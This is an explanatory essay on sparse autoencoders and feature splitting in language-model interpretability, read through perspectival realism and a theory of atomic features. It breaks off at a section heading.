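# Perspectival Realism About Neural Network Features and the Splitting of Features Across Dictionary Sizes

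## Features, sparse dictionaries and feature splitting

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain how a trained neural network produces its outputs by analyzing its internal computation. They usually assume that a network represents *features*, which are properties of the input such as "this text is in Arabic script" or "this passage is about San Francisco". To find features without deciding beforehand what to look for, they often train a *sparse dictionary*, a learned list of patterns that can be combined, a few at a time, to rebuild the network's internal states. The researcher chooses the length of the list, and lists of different lengths contain different entries. Where a short list has one entry for San Francisco, a longer one may have eleven. Perspectival realism, a position from the philosophy of science, is one answer to the question of which list, if any, describes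 what the network really contains.

### Activation vectors and directions

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, the *activation vector*. In a language model, the input is a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each token has its own vector at each layer. A vector of 512 numbers is also a point in a space of 512 dimensions, so researchers talk about directions and angles.

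The simplest way to read such a vector, one number at a time, mostly fails. In many layers each number is the output of one artificial neuron, and a single neuron can respond to unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons *polysemantic*, and we can infer little about the input from knowing that one of them is active.

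The *linear representation hypothesis* identifies features with directions instead of neurons. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), its core claims are that a network represents several concepts together by adding their vectors, and that it represents the intensity of a concept by the scale of its vector. The activation vector for a cheerful sentence in Arabic would then be, roughly, some amount of an "Arabic" direction plus some amount of a "cheerful" direction. Sharkey and colleagues report that researchers have shown the strong form of the hypothesis, which covers all concepts, to be false for some models. They also report that the weak form, which covers some concepts, has a good deal of support, for instance from linear probes (simple classifiers that detect a concept from the activations). *Towards a mathematical theory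 of superposition* (2026) notes that some interpretable features have a more complicated geometry than a single line.

### Superposition

A space of *d* dimensions has at most *d* mutually perpendicular directions, so a network that gave every feature its own perpendicular direction could represent at most *d* features. The *superposition hypothesis* is that networks exceed this limit by using directions that are only nearly perpendicular. High-dimensional spaces contain very many of these.

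Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, studied the idea in a deliberately tiny network in *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022). The input *x* lists the values of *n* features. A matrix *W* squeezes them into *d* dimensions, with *d* smaller than *n*, and the same matrix, turned on its side, tries to recover them:

$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{T}h + b)$$

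ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and *b* is a learned offset. Each column of *W* is one feature's direction in the smaller space.

Three colours can be represented in two dimensions, an example that *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* also uses, by placing their directions 120 degrees apart, so that the cosine of the angle between any two is −½. With *b* set to zero, if only red is present, with value 1, then $W^{T}h$ is (1, −½, −½). ReLU replaces the negative numbers with zeros, and the output (1, 0, 0) matches the input exactly. If red and green are both present, $W^{T}h$ is (½, ½, −1), and the output has only half the right amount of each. If all three are present, the vectors cancel and the output is zero. Sharing dimensions therefore works well only if features are *sparse*, which in this literature means that few are active at once. The off-diagonal entries of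 $W^{T}W$, here −½, measure the interference, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) treats as the distortion that comes with extra capacity.

When Elhage and colleagues trained the toy network on dense inputs, it represented the two most important features along perpendicular dimensions and dropped the rest. With sparser inputs, it represented more features than it had dimensions, with some interference between them. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) classifies the outcomes by an effective count *r* of represented features. Up to *r* = *d*, the directions can stay perpendicular. Between *d* and *n*, they have to overlap and some features are still missing. At *r* = *n*, every feature has a direction.

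This shows that superposition can arise from ordinary training when experimenters choose the features. Nobody has a list of the features in a real language model. Sharkey and colleagues consider it unclear whether the superposition hypothesis is "fundamentally valid or merely pragmatically useful".

### The sparse autoencoder

If superposition does occur, an analyst has to reverse what the toy network does. She starts with the compressed vector and tries to find both the directions and the few features that were active. This task is called dictionary learning, and interpretability researchers usually do it with a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a small two-layer network trained on the activation vectors of the network they want to study. Its units are called *latents*. Many papers call them "features", but a separate word is useful here because the dispute is about whether a latent matches a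 feature of the network.

The version in Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, starts with an encoder, which computes how active each latent is on an activation vector **x**:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{enc}} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i^{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

A decoder then rebuilds the vector as a weighted sum of learned directions, one for each of the *m* latents:

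$$\hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{m} f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{dec}}$$

Training adjusts all the weights to make the following quantity small on average:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\, \|\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{dec}}\|$$

The left-hand term is the reconstruction error. The right-hand term is a penalty on total activity (an "L1" penalty), which pushes most latents to zero on any given input. A higher coefficient λ gives sparser descriptions and worse reconstructions. The penalty includes the factor $\|\mathbf{w}_i^{\mathrm{dec}}\|$, the length of the decoder direction, because otherwise training could lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction, by shrinking every activation and lengthening every direction to match.

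A common variant, the TopK autoencoder, drops the penalty and fixes the number of active latents directly:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{TopK}\left(W^{\mathrm{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}^{\mathrm{enc}}\right)$$

The TopK function keeps the *k* largest entries and sets the rest to zero. Researchers usually add a loss term to reactivate permanently inactive latents.

Neither objective depends on what a latent means or on what the network's later layers do with the activation vector. If changing a latent's value alters the network's output in a way that fits the latent's apparent meaning, that is therefore evidence independent of the training objective. Templeton and colleagues found a latent for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they held it at ten times its highest observed value, the language model claimed to be the bridge. But an objective that rewards only accuracy and sparsity may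 also favour latents for reasons unrelated to how the network works.

Bricken and colleagues chose the SAE over stronger dictionary-learning algorithms, partly because it handles very large datasets better and partly because they worried that a sufficiently powerful algorithm might find structure in the activations that the network itself cannot access. An SAE resembles one of the network's own layers, so its ability to extract structure should be similar to the network's.

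### Width, sparsity level and the comparison of latents

The two most important settings here are width and sparsity level. *Width* is the number of latents, written *m* in the equations, and sets how many directions the dictionary has. The *sparsity level* is the number of latents active on one input, either exactly (*k* in a TopK autoencoder) or on average (usually written L0). Width can be far larger than the sparsity level. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with between one million and 34 million latents, and in each of them fewer than 300 were active on an average token. The reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained.

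A dictionary's nominal width can also overstate how many working latents it has. In the smallest of these dictionaries, roughly 2% of the latents were "dead", meaning that they never became active over a sample of ten million tokens. The share was 35% in the middle dictionary and 65% in the largest, which left the 34-million dictionary with about 12 million working latents. A wider dictionary is not always better. Sharkey and colleagues point out that making dictionaries ever larger and sparser eventually produces one latent per data point, which reconstructs well but explains nothing.

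To say that a latent in one dictionary corresponds to a latent in another, researchers need a measure of likeness. The usual one is the cosine of the angle between their decoder directions:

$$\cos(\mathbf{u}, \mathbf{v}) = \frac{\mathbf{u} \cdot \mathbf{v}}{\|\mathbf{u}\|\,\|\mathbf{v}\|}$$

Cosine similarity equals 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) take each latent of a larger dictionary and find its highest cosine similarity with any latent of a smaller one. They call the latent *novel* if this value is below a threshold, and a *reconstruction* latent, which captures information the smaller dictionary already captures, if it is above. After exploratory analysis, they set the threshold at 0.7 for dictionaries trained on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, and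 at 0.4 for those trained on Google's Gemma 2. Whether two latents count as the same therefore depends on a threshold that differs between the two models.

The cosine also compares only what two latents contribute to the reconstruction, not when they become active. Latents that make similar contributions can be active on different tokens. Neel Nanda's replication of the work of Bricken and colleagues found a median cosine of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder weights. Bricken and colleagues traced splitting with a different measure, which compares the activity of two latents over the tokens on which one of them is active.

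### The first reports of splitting

Bricken and colleagues studied a transformer, the standard design for language models, with a single layer and 512 neurons. They trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on eight billion of its activation vectors. As the width grew, latents appeared in clusters, and those in the same cluster had related meanings and small angles between them. Bricken and colleagues called this *feature splitting*.

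Their best-known case concerns base64, a scheme for writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a few symbols. The dictionary of width 512 had one base64 latent, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. At width 4,096 there were three, which together appeared to cover the same tokens, and at width 16,384 there were many more. Of the three at width 4,096, one preferred letters and another digits. This distinction makes sense given how the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, works. It would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token, so after a token with a single digit the next token cannot begin with another. The digit latent did give much less support to digits as the next token.

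The remaining latent had no obvious rule. One clue was that it responded strongly to the token "ICAgICAg", which is base64 for six spaces. Closer inspection showed that the latent tended to respond to base64 strings that encode ordinary readable text, while the top examples for the letter and digit latents contained no such strings. Nobody had been looking for this distinction, so it is hard to attribute to the researchers' expectations, though the method may still have contributed to it.

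A latent for the word "the" in mathematical prose was replaced in wider dictionaries by latents for "the" in machine learning, in abstract algebra and in writing on gravitation. The machine learning latent made "dataset" and "classifier" more likely, while the algebra latent made "quotient" and "subgroup" more likely. The latents did not form a family tree, because some both split and merged between one width and the next, so a specific latent could descend from several broad ones.

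Templeton and colleagues also trained three dictionaries on middle-layer activations from Claude 3 Sonnet, a production language model that Anthropic released in March 2024. The dictionaries had 1,048,576, 4,194,304 and 33,554,432 latents. A San Francisco latent in the smallest split into two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. The larger dictionaries also had latents for earthquakes with no nearby counterpart in the smallest, so widening a dictionary adds new subjects as well as splitting old ones. Even the largest had latents for only about 60% of the London boroughs, although the model could list them all.

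*A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith et al., 2024) gives a simple example of feature splitting, in which "math" splits into "algebra" and "geometry". The paper also describes *feature absorption*, a related but less orderly effect in which a general latent fails to activate on cases it should cover because a more specific latent activates instead.

Researchers and philosophers have interpreted these observations in three ways. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that a dictionary of unlimited width would return one ideal set of features, and that narrower dictionaries give a less specific version of that set. A rival explanation is that splitting results from the fitting objective, because rebuilding a vector from one specialised latent often incurs a smaller sparsity penalty than rebuilding it from two general ones, whether or not the network has a separate feature for the combination.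 Perspectival realists hold that a narrow and a wide dictionary can both describe real structure, each from a perspective defined by its width and other settings, as a road atlas and a street plan can both be right about the same city.

Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether networks are fundamentally made of features or whether features are only a convenient description after the fact. Realists about features hold that a network has a structure that does not depend on who describes it or why, and that a good dictionary captures some of that structure. Instrumentalists hold that features are tools for predicting and controlling the network, and that they can be useful without corresponding to anything inside it.

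## Perspectival realism and what it says about features

Perspectival realism lies between realism and instrumentalism. Its defenders agree with realists that the world's structure does not depend on what anyone thinks about it. They add that scientists always describe the world from a perspective, using particular instruments, models and questions, and that nobody can step outside all perspectives to check which description is right. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perspectivism in Science* dates perspectival realism, as a view about science, to this century and notes that it has no agreed definition.

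Much of the appeal of perspectival realism comes from the problem of inconsistent models, a difficulty for ordinary scientific realism. Realists usually argue that a theory's success is a reason to think it at least approximately true. But scientists often use several successful models of the same thing, and those models may contradict each other. If success is a sign of truth, the thing would seem to have incompatible properties. Two sparse dictionaries for the same network raise a mild form of this problem, since both reconstruct the activation vectors tolerably well but break them into different features.

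### Colour vision and scientific instruments

Ronald Giere, a philosopher of science, set out the first contemporary version of the view in *Scientific Perspectivism* (2006), which drew heavily on colour vision. The colour a person sees depends on both the light entering the eye and the eye itself. Most people have three types of cone, the retinal cells that make colour vision possible, but some have only two. Red berries among green leaves may stand out to someone with three types and hardly stand out to someone with two, although the same light reaches both. Neither is mistaken about the bush, but the light limits what each can see. Giere concluded that visual experience is a joint product of the world and the visual system.

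He then argued that scientific instruments are like eyes in this respect. Modern science depends on observation with instruments, and any instrument responds to only some aspects of a thing. A telescope on the Compton Gamma Ray Observatory, for example, detected only gamma rays within a certain energy range. In another of his examples, a CAT scanner combines X-ray photographs into an image of the brain's structure, while a PET scanner uses gamma rays to show where the brain is active. The two images represent different properties of the same brain, and a physician chooses a scanner according to what she wants to know.

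The last step extends the argument to theories. Giere regarded a theory as a set of models, and he held that people use a model to represent some features of a thing for some purpose. Models are therefore as selective as instruments. No model fits its target in every respect, so he thought scientists are entitled to claim only that a model is similar to its target in the respects that matter for their purpose. He held that claims can be true only within a perspective. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this view as hard to reconcile with the usual realist commitment that we can have justified true beliefs about a mind-independent world, and as realist in spirit but not fully realist.

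On Giere's account, a dictionary with a single base64 latent would be similar enough to the network for some purposes and not for others. The sentence "the network represents base64" would be true only within the perspective of a given dictionary. Anyone who thinks that a narrow and a wide dictionary are both right about the network, without qualification, needs a stronger view than Giere's.

### Massimi's realism about phenomena

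Massimi's *Perspectival Realism* (2022) defends a version of the view in which truth does not depend on perspective. She is a realist about phenomena rather than about theories or unobservable entities, and she mainly asks how communities in very different circumstances come to have reliable knowledge of one world. She defines a perspective as the whole practice of a real scientific community at a given time, including the claims its members make, the experimental and theoretical resources they use to make them, and the principles they use to justify trusting those resources.

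Massimi holds that the way scientists justify their claims depends on their perspective, but that truth is "ultimately a matter of correspondence with the way the world is" (quoted in a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews). For example, Newton and today's particle physicists both want their claims to be precise, but what counts as precise depends on the instruments and theories of the time. A community with other resources can still assess one of Newton's claims and keep or withdraw it, but whether the claim is true does not depend on who assesses it.

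One of her three main cases is the atomic nucleus. Physicists have more than two dozen models of it, and the two most prevalent give conflicting accounts of what kind of thing a nucleus is. The liquid drop model treats it as a drop of classical fluid, while the shell model treats it as a quantum system in which protons and neutrons occupy separate orbitals. According to *Models of the Nucleus*, physicists use the liquid drop model to explain fission and scattering, and the shell model to explain nuclear decay and the excitation of single protons or neutrons. Margaret Morrison, another philosopher of science, concluded from this case that perspectivism is instrumentalism under a new name.

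Massimi replies that the contradiction is a threat only if we expect each model to be a map, with parts that correspond one to one to parts of the nucleus. She prefers to treat models as *inferential blueprints*. An architect's blueprint simplifies and distorts, but different trades share it, use it to work out what to do, and can revise it as they go. Jack Ritchie's review, *Perspectival Realism by Michela Massimi* (2023), gives the example of a climate model, which may help urban planners decide how to reduce flood risks and give climate scientists a reason to improve their models of cloud cover. The inferences that a blueprint supports are conditional. For example, if we conceive of the nucleus as the shell model describes it, then nuclei with certain numbers of protons or neutrons should be stable. A scientist can use such an inference to learn what may be the case, but she needs evidence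 from elsewhere to find out whether it is.

In the nuclear case, that evidence came from people with different interests. In Ritchie's account, meteorologists studying the atmosphere sent up balloons in various places and found that the proportions of the gases in its lowest layer do not change with altitude. Scientists studying rocks and meteorites used methods such as X-ray crystallography to find that some nuclei with particular numbers of neutrons are abundant in both. Together these results pointed to a stable pattern of abundances throughout the universe. Experiments on stability and observations of abundance also revealed the "magic numbers", such as 50 and 82, at which nuclei are unusually stable. In 1949, Jensen, Haxel and Suess published the shell model, and Maria Goeppert Mayer published it independently. Bonolis, in *Prof. Dr. J. Hans Daniel Jensen*, credits the model with the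 first coherent explanation of these numbers. Later models have kept its central mechanism, a coupling between the spin of a proton or neutron and its orbital motion.

Massimi is a realist about the stability of nuclei and its dependence on their composition, an example of what she calls a *modally robust phenomenon*. She defines a phenomenon as a stable event that differently placed communities could infer from different kinds of data. The word "modally" refers to this "could", so a phenomenon does not have to turn up in every experiment. The event is stable because of a *lawlike dependency*, a regular relation between features of the world, such as the relation between the electrical nature of cathode rays and the way they bend in a magnetic field. Massimi holds that such dependencies would be the same even if no scientist had ever studied them.

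Modal robustness, however, depends partly on us. Massimi calls it a secondary quality, the traditional philosophical term for qualities such as colour that involve a perceiver as well as a thing. It arises from the stability of the event, the data that are evidence of this stability, and the communities able to draw the inference from those data. Cathode rays would bend even if nobody studied them, but identifying the bending as a phenomenon requires investigators. Critics doubt that the two halves of this account are compatible. Ritchie, for example, wonders why Massimi does not place the modal element in the world, since she already accepts lawlike dependencies that belong to no perspective.

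### Four claims about features

Nobody appears to have defended perspectival realism about neural network features under that name. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues come close to part of it by arguing that sparse autoencoders do not find a unique and complete list of features, and by suggesting that researchers could choose a dictionary size to suit their task. An instrumentalist could accept this advice, since a dictionary size can be useful without revealing anything real. Bricken and colleagues come close to another part by treating a narrow dictionary as a less specific version of a wide one rather than a mistake, but they also conjectured that there is an ideal list of features behind both.

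The following four claims are therefore a reconstruction. Giere and Massimi developed perspectival realism for vision, brain imaging, nuclear physics, climate science and the study of reading difficulties, and the claims here extend it to neural networks.

1. Researchers always decompose activation vectors from a vantage point, that is, under some choice of width, sparsity level, data, architecture and layer.
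2. What a good decomposition describes is in the network, and would be there if nobody had trained a dictionary.
3. No vantage point is best for every purpose.
4. Researchers are entitled to count as real what they could find again from other vantage points.

The claim about vantage points comes mainly from Giere, and the claims about what is in the network and what researchers could find again come mainly from Massimi. Both support the claim that no vantage point is best. A person could accept some of these claims and reject others. Someone who believes in one true list of features can agree that researchers choose a width, that a narrow dictionary describes something real and that repeated discovery is good evidence, but rejects the claim that no list is best. Someone who blames the fitting objective for splitting doubts instead that the additional latents of a wide dictionary describe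 anything in the network.

### The base64 latent and its three successors

When Bricken and colleagues widened their dictionary from 512 to 4,096 latents, the single base64 latent split into three, one each for letters, digits and encoded readable text. Both dictionaries were for the same layer of the same small model, so only the analysts' choices had changed.

The analysts chose the number of latents, but they did not choose to have one for base64. Similarly, an astronomer chooses a range of energies to observe but not what she will find there. The comparison fails in one respect, because a gamma-ray telescope never receives visible light, whereas a sparse autoencoder receives the whole activation vector, and an interpretability researcher can read and alter every number in it. A dictionary is selective because it has a limited number of latents and can use only a few of them on each token.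 It is therefore perspectival because of the limit on how much it can describe at once, not because of limited access to the network.

Mazviita Chirimuuta, a philosopher who has criticised the visual metaphor of perspective, distinguishes three ideas that people conflate when they use it. A perspective may be partial, it may reflect someone's interests, and it may result from an interaction with the thing studied. A sparse dictionary is clearly partial, because its reconstructions leave out some of the activation vector. It reflects interests more loosely, through the choice of width and the demand for sparsity. It fits the idea of interaction less well, because Chirimuuta has in mind a physical manipulation that changes the thing, like touch, and training a dictionary changes nothing in the network. Changing a latent's value while the network runs is much closer to what she describes.

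Massimi's notion of a perspective is also far broader than a dictionary width. Two dictionaries that one team trains in the same year, with the same methods and standards of evidence, belong to a single perspective in her sense. The vantage points in the four claims are closer to Giere's instruments, and defending those claims with Massimi's account stretches it.

The harder question is whether one latent and three latents can both describe what is in the network. They would contradict each other if each dictionary came with the claim that its list is complete, for then the network would have exactly one base64 feature and also exactly three. Without that claim they need not conflict, as a small calculation with invented numbers shows. Suppose that the activation vector of every base64 token has a shared part **c**, of length 1. Suppose that it also has one of three smaller parts, each of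 length ½: **s**₁ for letters, **s**₂ for digits and **s**₃ for encoded text. Let all four parts be perpendicular to each other and the three kinds of token be equally common. If a dictionary has only one latent for all these tokens, the direction with the smallest average squared error is the mean of their vectors:

$$\mathbf{m} = \mathbf{c} + \tfrac{1}{3}(\mathbf{s}_1 + \mathbf{s}_2 + \mathbf{s}_3)$$

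Each token's vector has a squared length of 1.25, and this one direction accounts for about 1.08 of it, or 87%. A dictionary with three latents, along **c** + **s**₁, **c** + **s**₂ and **c** + **s**₃, accounts for all of it. The cosine between any two of these directions is 0.8, so they form a tight cluster, much like the clusters that Bricken and colleagues saw. The single latent correctly describes what the tokens have in common but omits a difference between them that the three latents include. Both descriptions are accurate, although the wider dictionary's is more detailed.

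The same example shows why it is hard to count features. A dictionary with four latents, along **c**, **s**₁, **s**₂ and **s**₃, also reconstructs every vector exactly, with two latents active at a time instead of one. Exact reconstruction therefore cannot settle whether there are three base64 features or four. This is awkward for a realist about entities, who thinks the question has an answer. It matters less to a realist about phenomena, who does not begin with a count. She would claim that the activations depend in a regular way on whether a string is base64 and on what kind of token it contains.

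Dependencies on the output side give better evidence, because the autoencoder's objective does not depend on the network's predictions. The digit latent made another digit less likely as the next token, which fits how the tokenizer merges digits. The language model had learned to predict this way before anyone trained a dictionary, and would have done so even if nobody ever had. In that sense the digit latent describes something in the network, and this is a stronger sense than some perspectivists would want. Hasok Chang, for example, argues that we have access to the world only through concepts, so what exists is relative to a conceptual framework. On his view, "one base64 feature" and "three base64 features" could each be true within its own framework, with no further fact about the network for either to match.

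Which width is best depends on what someone wants to know. A researcher who wants to find the base64 strings in a large collection of text needs only the single latent. With three, she would also have to discover that they belong together. To explain why the model predicts a letter after a digit, she needs the digit latent, which the narrow dictionary lacks. To find out whether the model distinguishes encoded prose from other encoded data, she needs the latent that responds to readable text. Physicists choose between the liquid drop and shell models in a similar way, although the dictionaries, unlike those models, do not contradict each other. The researcher can also keep both dictionaries and record that the three latents cover the same tokens as the one. Sandra Mitchell, who defends an integrative perspectivism, would recommend something like this, since she thinks that knowledge comes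 from combining partial models.

Ritchie, drawing on Massimi's account of natural kinds, discusses whether heavy water is really water. Someone interested in atomic structure has good reasons to say yes, but a biologist might say no, since heavy water is poisonous. Whether the letter latent and the digit latent are "the same feature" could likewise depend on a purpose, even though the facts about tokens and predictions do not. Potochnik, in a critical notice for *The Philosophical Quarterly*, would go further than Massimi. She suggests that scientists may group phenomena into classes that cut across each other, each for its own purpose, and that we should not expect those classes to come together into single kinds. Some latents in Bricken and colleagues' dictionaries both split and merged as the width increased, which fits her suggestion better than it fits a tidy hierarchy from general to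 specific.

None of this proves that there is no best width. If splitting stopped at some width, and the list of features at that width could be used to answer every question that any other list could, the perspectival realist would be wrong to deny that a privileged list exists. Her position therefore relies partly on a prediction about what further dictionaries will contain.

The remaining claim concerns when a researcher may count something as real. For Massimi, stable events would exist without us, and the possibility of finding them from several perspectives justifies our claims about them. The claim should therefore not mean that being found again makes something real. Nor should it require a latent to appear in every dictionary. The narrow dictionary's lack of a digit latent is no more evidence against the digit distinction than a CAT scan is evidence that the brain is inactive. On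 this reading, the general base64 latent is a good candidate for being counted as real. Its exact direction may not recur at dictionary size 4,096, but a researcher could still find that the model treats base64 strings differently from other text by checking when any of the latent's three successors is active.

It is less clear how much a second dictionary adds. Potochnik asks whether Massimi's examples of agreement across perspectives might involve partly shared perspectives, in which case the differences between them may not be what secures the knowledge. Her question is even more pressing for dictionaries. The meteorologists with their balloons and the scientists with their meteorites shared little equipment, so a fault in one method was unlikely to appear in the other. But two autoencoders of different widths are trained with the same kind of objective on data from the same source. If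 that objective tends to produce latents that match nothing in the network, it may well produce similar ones at both widths.

The best support for the three successors therefore comes from evidence that does not rely on a dictionary. The behaviour of the tokenizer supports the digit latent, and anyone can check it without an autoencoder. For the latent that responds to encoded text, a researcher can decode the strings and see whether they contain readable words. This check shows that the distinction exists in the data and that the latent follows it, but not that the model uses the distinction in its predictions. The letter latent has the least independent support, because we know that it activates preferentially on letters but not yet what the model does with it.

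## The view that wider dictionaries approach a finite set of true features

A simpler explanation of the base64 latents is that a dictionary of width 512 is too small. On this view, a network has one definite list of features. A narrow dictionary misses some of them and merges others, the way a weak telescope shows a double star as a single point of light. Splitting is then a sign that the dictionary is incomplete, and it would stop once the dictionary was wide enough.

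### The conjecture of true features

Bricken and colleagues proposed this explanation in 2023, when they first reported splitting. They conjectured that "true features" often come in groups that point in nearly the same direction, because features with similar effects on the output need similar neuron activations. For example, a network may have several features for full stops in different kinds of text. All of them would make a space and a capital letter more likely to come next, so their directions would be close together. A dictionary with few latents would have one direction for the whole group, and a wider dictionary would separate the group's members.

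The conjecture also explains some odd latents. Narrow dictionaries had many latents that were active on every instance of one token, such as "P" at the start of a word, and on nothing else. The network hardly needed this layer for such a simple task, since other parts of it could learn which tokens tend to follow "P". Wider dictionaries had many latents for "P", each active in a different context and with different effects on the network's predictions. Bricken and colleagues concluded that the narrow dictionaries had merged these into a single latent.

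If this view is right, the choice of width matters less than it might seem, because a narrow dictionary gives a usable summary of the full list of true features. But its proponents did not work out when such a list would be unique, or how a researcher could recognise it. The view also implies that the most specific features are the true ones. The general base64 latent would then mix several specific features and would not correspond to a general base64 feature.

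### Atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, developed a mathematical theory that treats general features differently. They call the true features *atomic features*, or atoms, and start from one postulate. There is a list of *M* atoms, each with a direction $\mathbf{a}_i$ of length 1, such that the activation vector for every input *x* is exactly

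$$f(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{M} z_i(x)\,\mathbf{a}_i$$

The strength $z_i(x)$ of an atom is never negative, and at most *K* atoms are active on any input. If *A* is the matrix with these directions as its columns, the postulate also requires, for some constant γ between 0 and 1, that

$$\|A\mathbf{v}\| \ge \gamma\,\|\mathbf{v}\| \quad \text{for every } \mathbf{v} \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

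This inequality ensures that each activation vector has only one description using at most *K* atoms. If two different descriptions of this kind gave the same vector, their difference would have at most 2*K* nonzero entries and *A* would send it to zero, which the inequality forbids. The inequality is a stronger form of a classical condition that *Enforcing Orderedness to Improve Feature Consistency* (2025) explains in terms of the *spark* of a dictionary, the smallest number of its directions that can cancel each other out. The atoms can still greatly outnumber the dimensions. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026), the same three researchers showed that a layer can hold exponentially many features relative to its number of neurons, even if later layers must read them linearly.

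So far, this leaves open whether a different dictionary might work just as well. Peng and colleagues proved that hardly any rival is possible if the atoms meet a condition called *richness*. Suppose that another dictionary, with *m* directions and at most *k* active at once, satisfies the same kind of inequality and also reproduces every activation vector exactly. It must then be the atomic dictionary, perhaps with its entries in a different order, if any of the following holds:

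- *k* is less than *K*;
- *m* equals *M* and *k* equals *K*;
- *m* is less than *M* and *k* is less than 2*K*.

Describing the vectors exactly therefore takes at least as many active directions as describing them with the atoms, and a shorter list of directions sometimes requires at least twice as many to be active at once. Earlier theorems mostly compared dictionaries of the same size and sparsity level, although *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) also covers the case where the number of features is unknown and identifies the smallest set.

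Richness means that every combination of *K* atoms occurs, and in proportions so varied that no finite collection of lower-dimensional subspaces contains all the cases. This is an idealisation, because a model with a maximum input length has finitely many possible inputs, and finitely many points always fit on finitely many lines.

The richness condition also explains why the theorem does not settle the base64 example of the previous section, in which a dictionary of three latents and one of four were both exact. Both worked because the shared part and the smaller part always occurred in the same ratio. If the ratio varied, the vectors for letters would spread out over part of a plane, and one latent could not reconstruct them all. Richness requires this variation and also tokens that are both letters and digits. Families of related features, where most splitting occurs, do not meet the condition.

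Peng and colleagues stress that their theorem does not prove that atoms exist, and they suggest that a sceptic could take the strength of its conclusion as evidence against the postulate. Another reason for doubt is that some representations seem to have a shape that no single direction captures, such as a ring for the days of the year. Peng and colleagues reply that atoms that tend to be active together can produce such shapes. They recovered a comparable structure for 366 dates from the activity of twelve month-related latents, without using the latents' directions.

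### What an undersized dictionary recovers

Nobody knows *M*, and it may be far larger than the width of any dictionary in use. Peng and colleagues therefore also studied dictionaries that are too small to hold every atom. Their *recovery principle* is that a wider dictionary recovers more of the atoms, starting with the most common ones in the training data.

For the theorem, they assume that exactly *K* atoms are active on each input, that no atom always accompanies another, and that strengths vary over the whole range from 0 to 1. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which atom *i* is active, and rank the atoms from most to least common. The *tail mass* *T*(*m*) is the sum of these shares for all atoms beyond rank *m*. Consider a dictionary that has *m* latents, allows *K* of them to be active, satisfies the same inequality as the atoms, and has an error within a constant factor of the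 lowest possible. It recovers every atom for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

An atom is recovered if at least one latent has nearly the same direction and is active on nearly the same inputs. The constant *C* depends on how close the match must be, but not on *m* or *M*.

The proof begins with a simple dictionary that keeps the *m* most common atoms and drops the rest. Its average error is at most *K* times the tail mass, and a well-trained dictionary's error cannot be much higher. If the trained dictionary badly misrepresented an atom far more common than the whole tail, that alone would push its error above the limit. The harder step is to show that the dictionary needs a latent for each common atom and cannot use mixtures of latents instead. Suppose two atoms are active at a time. Inputs with "tree" and "sidewalk" lie in one plane, and inputs with "tree" and "car" lie in another. If pairs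 of latents reproduce both planes accurately, the two pairs must share a latent close to the line where the planes meet, which is the direction for "tree".

A calculation shows how much the theorem promises. Suppose that prevalence falls with the square of rank, so that $p_i$ is proportional to 1/*i*², and set *C* to 1. The tail mass beyond rank *m* is then roughly proportional to 1/*m*, and the condition becomes

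$$\frac{1}{i^2} \ge \frac{1}{m}, \qquad \text{or} \qquad i \le \sqrt{m}$$

At width 4,096, the theorem guarantees the 64 most common atoms, and at width 131,072 it guarantees the 362 most common. The second dictionary is 32 times as wide but has fewer than six times as many guaranteed atoms, so the number of guaranteed atoms falls from 1.6% of the width to 0.3%.

Even this is generous, because the true constant *C* is far larger than 1. The choices made in the proof, with two active atoms per input and the most favourable values for everything else, give a *C* of more than 10¹⁹. With that constant, the condition would not cover even the most common atom in this example at any trainable width. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect common atoms to appear first, but it does not provide usable numbers.

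Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, but they found that dictionaries do much better on simulated data. They generated vectors from 4,096 known atoms, with eight active at a time, and trained dictionaries of several widths on them. In one typical setting, 93.6% to 96.1% of the latents at each narrower width had counterparts with similar activity at every larger width. The recovery principle therefore seems to work well when the postulate is true by design.

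It is less certain that the theorem applies to real autoencoders. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) proves that they recover features when those features are extremely sparse. But according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), researchers have little understanding of whether the dictionaries of trained autoencoders meet the conditions for unique recovery, and the usual encoder may be too simple to find the right combination of latents. The account of very wide dictionaries also depends on the postulate that sparse features generated the data. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) does not assume this and gives a different account.

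If the recovery principle is right, the training data determine the order in which atoms appear. A dictionary trained on legal texts and one trained on recipes would begin with different atoms, but both would draw on the same list. Those who believe in a true list can therefore explain why dictionaries differ so much.

### Parents and children

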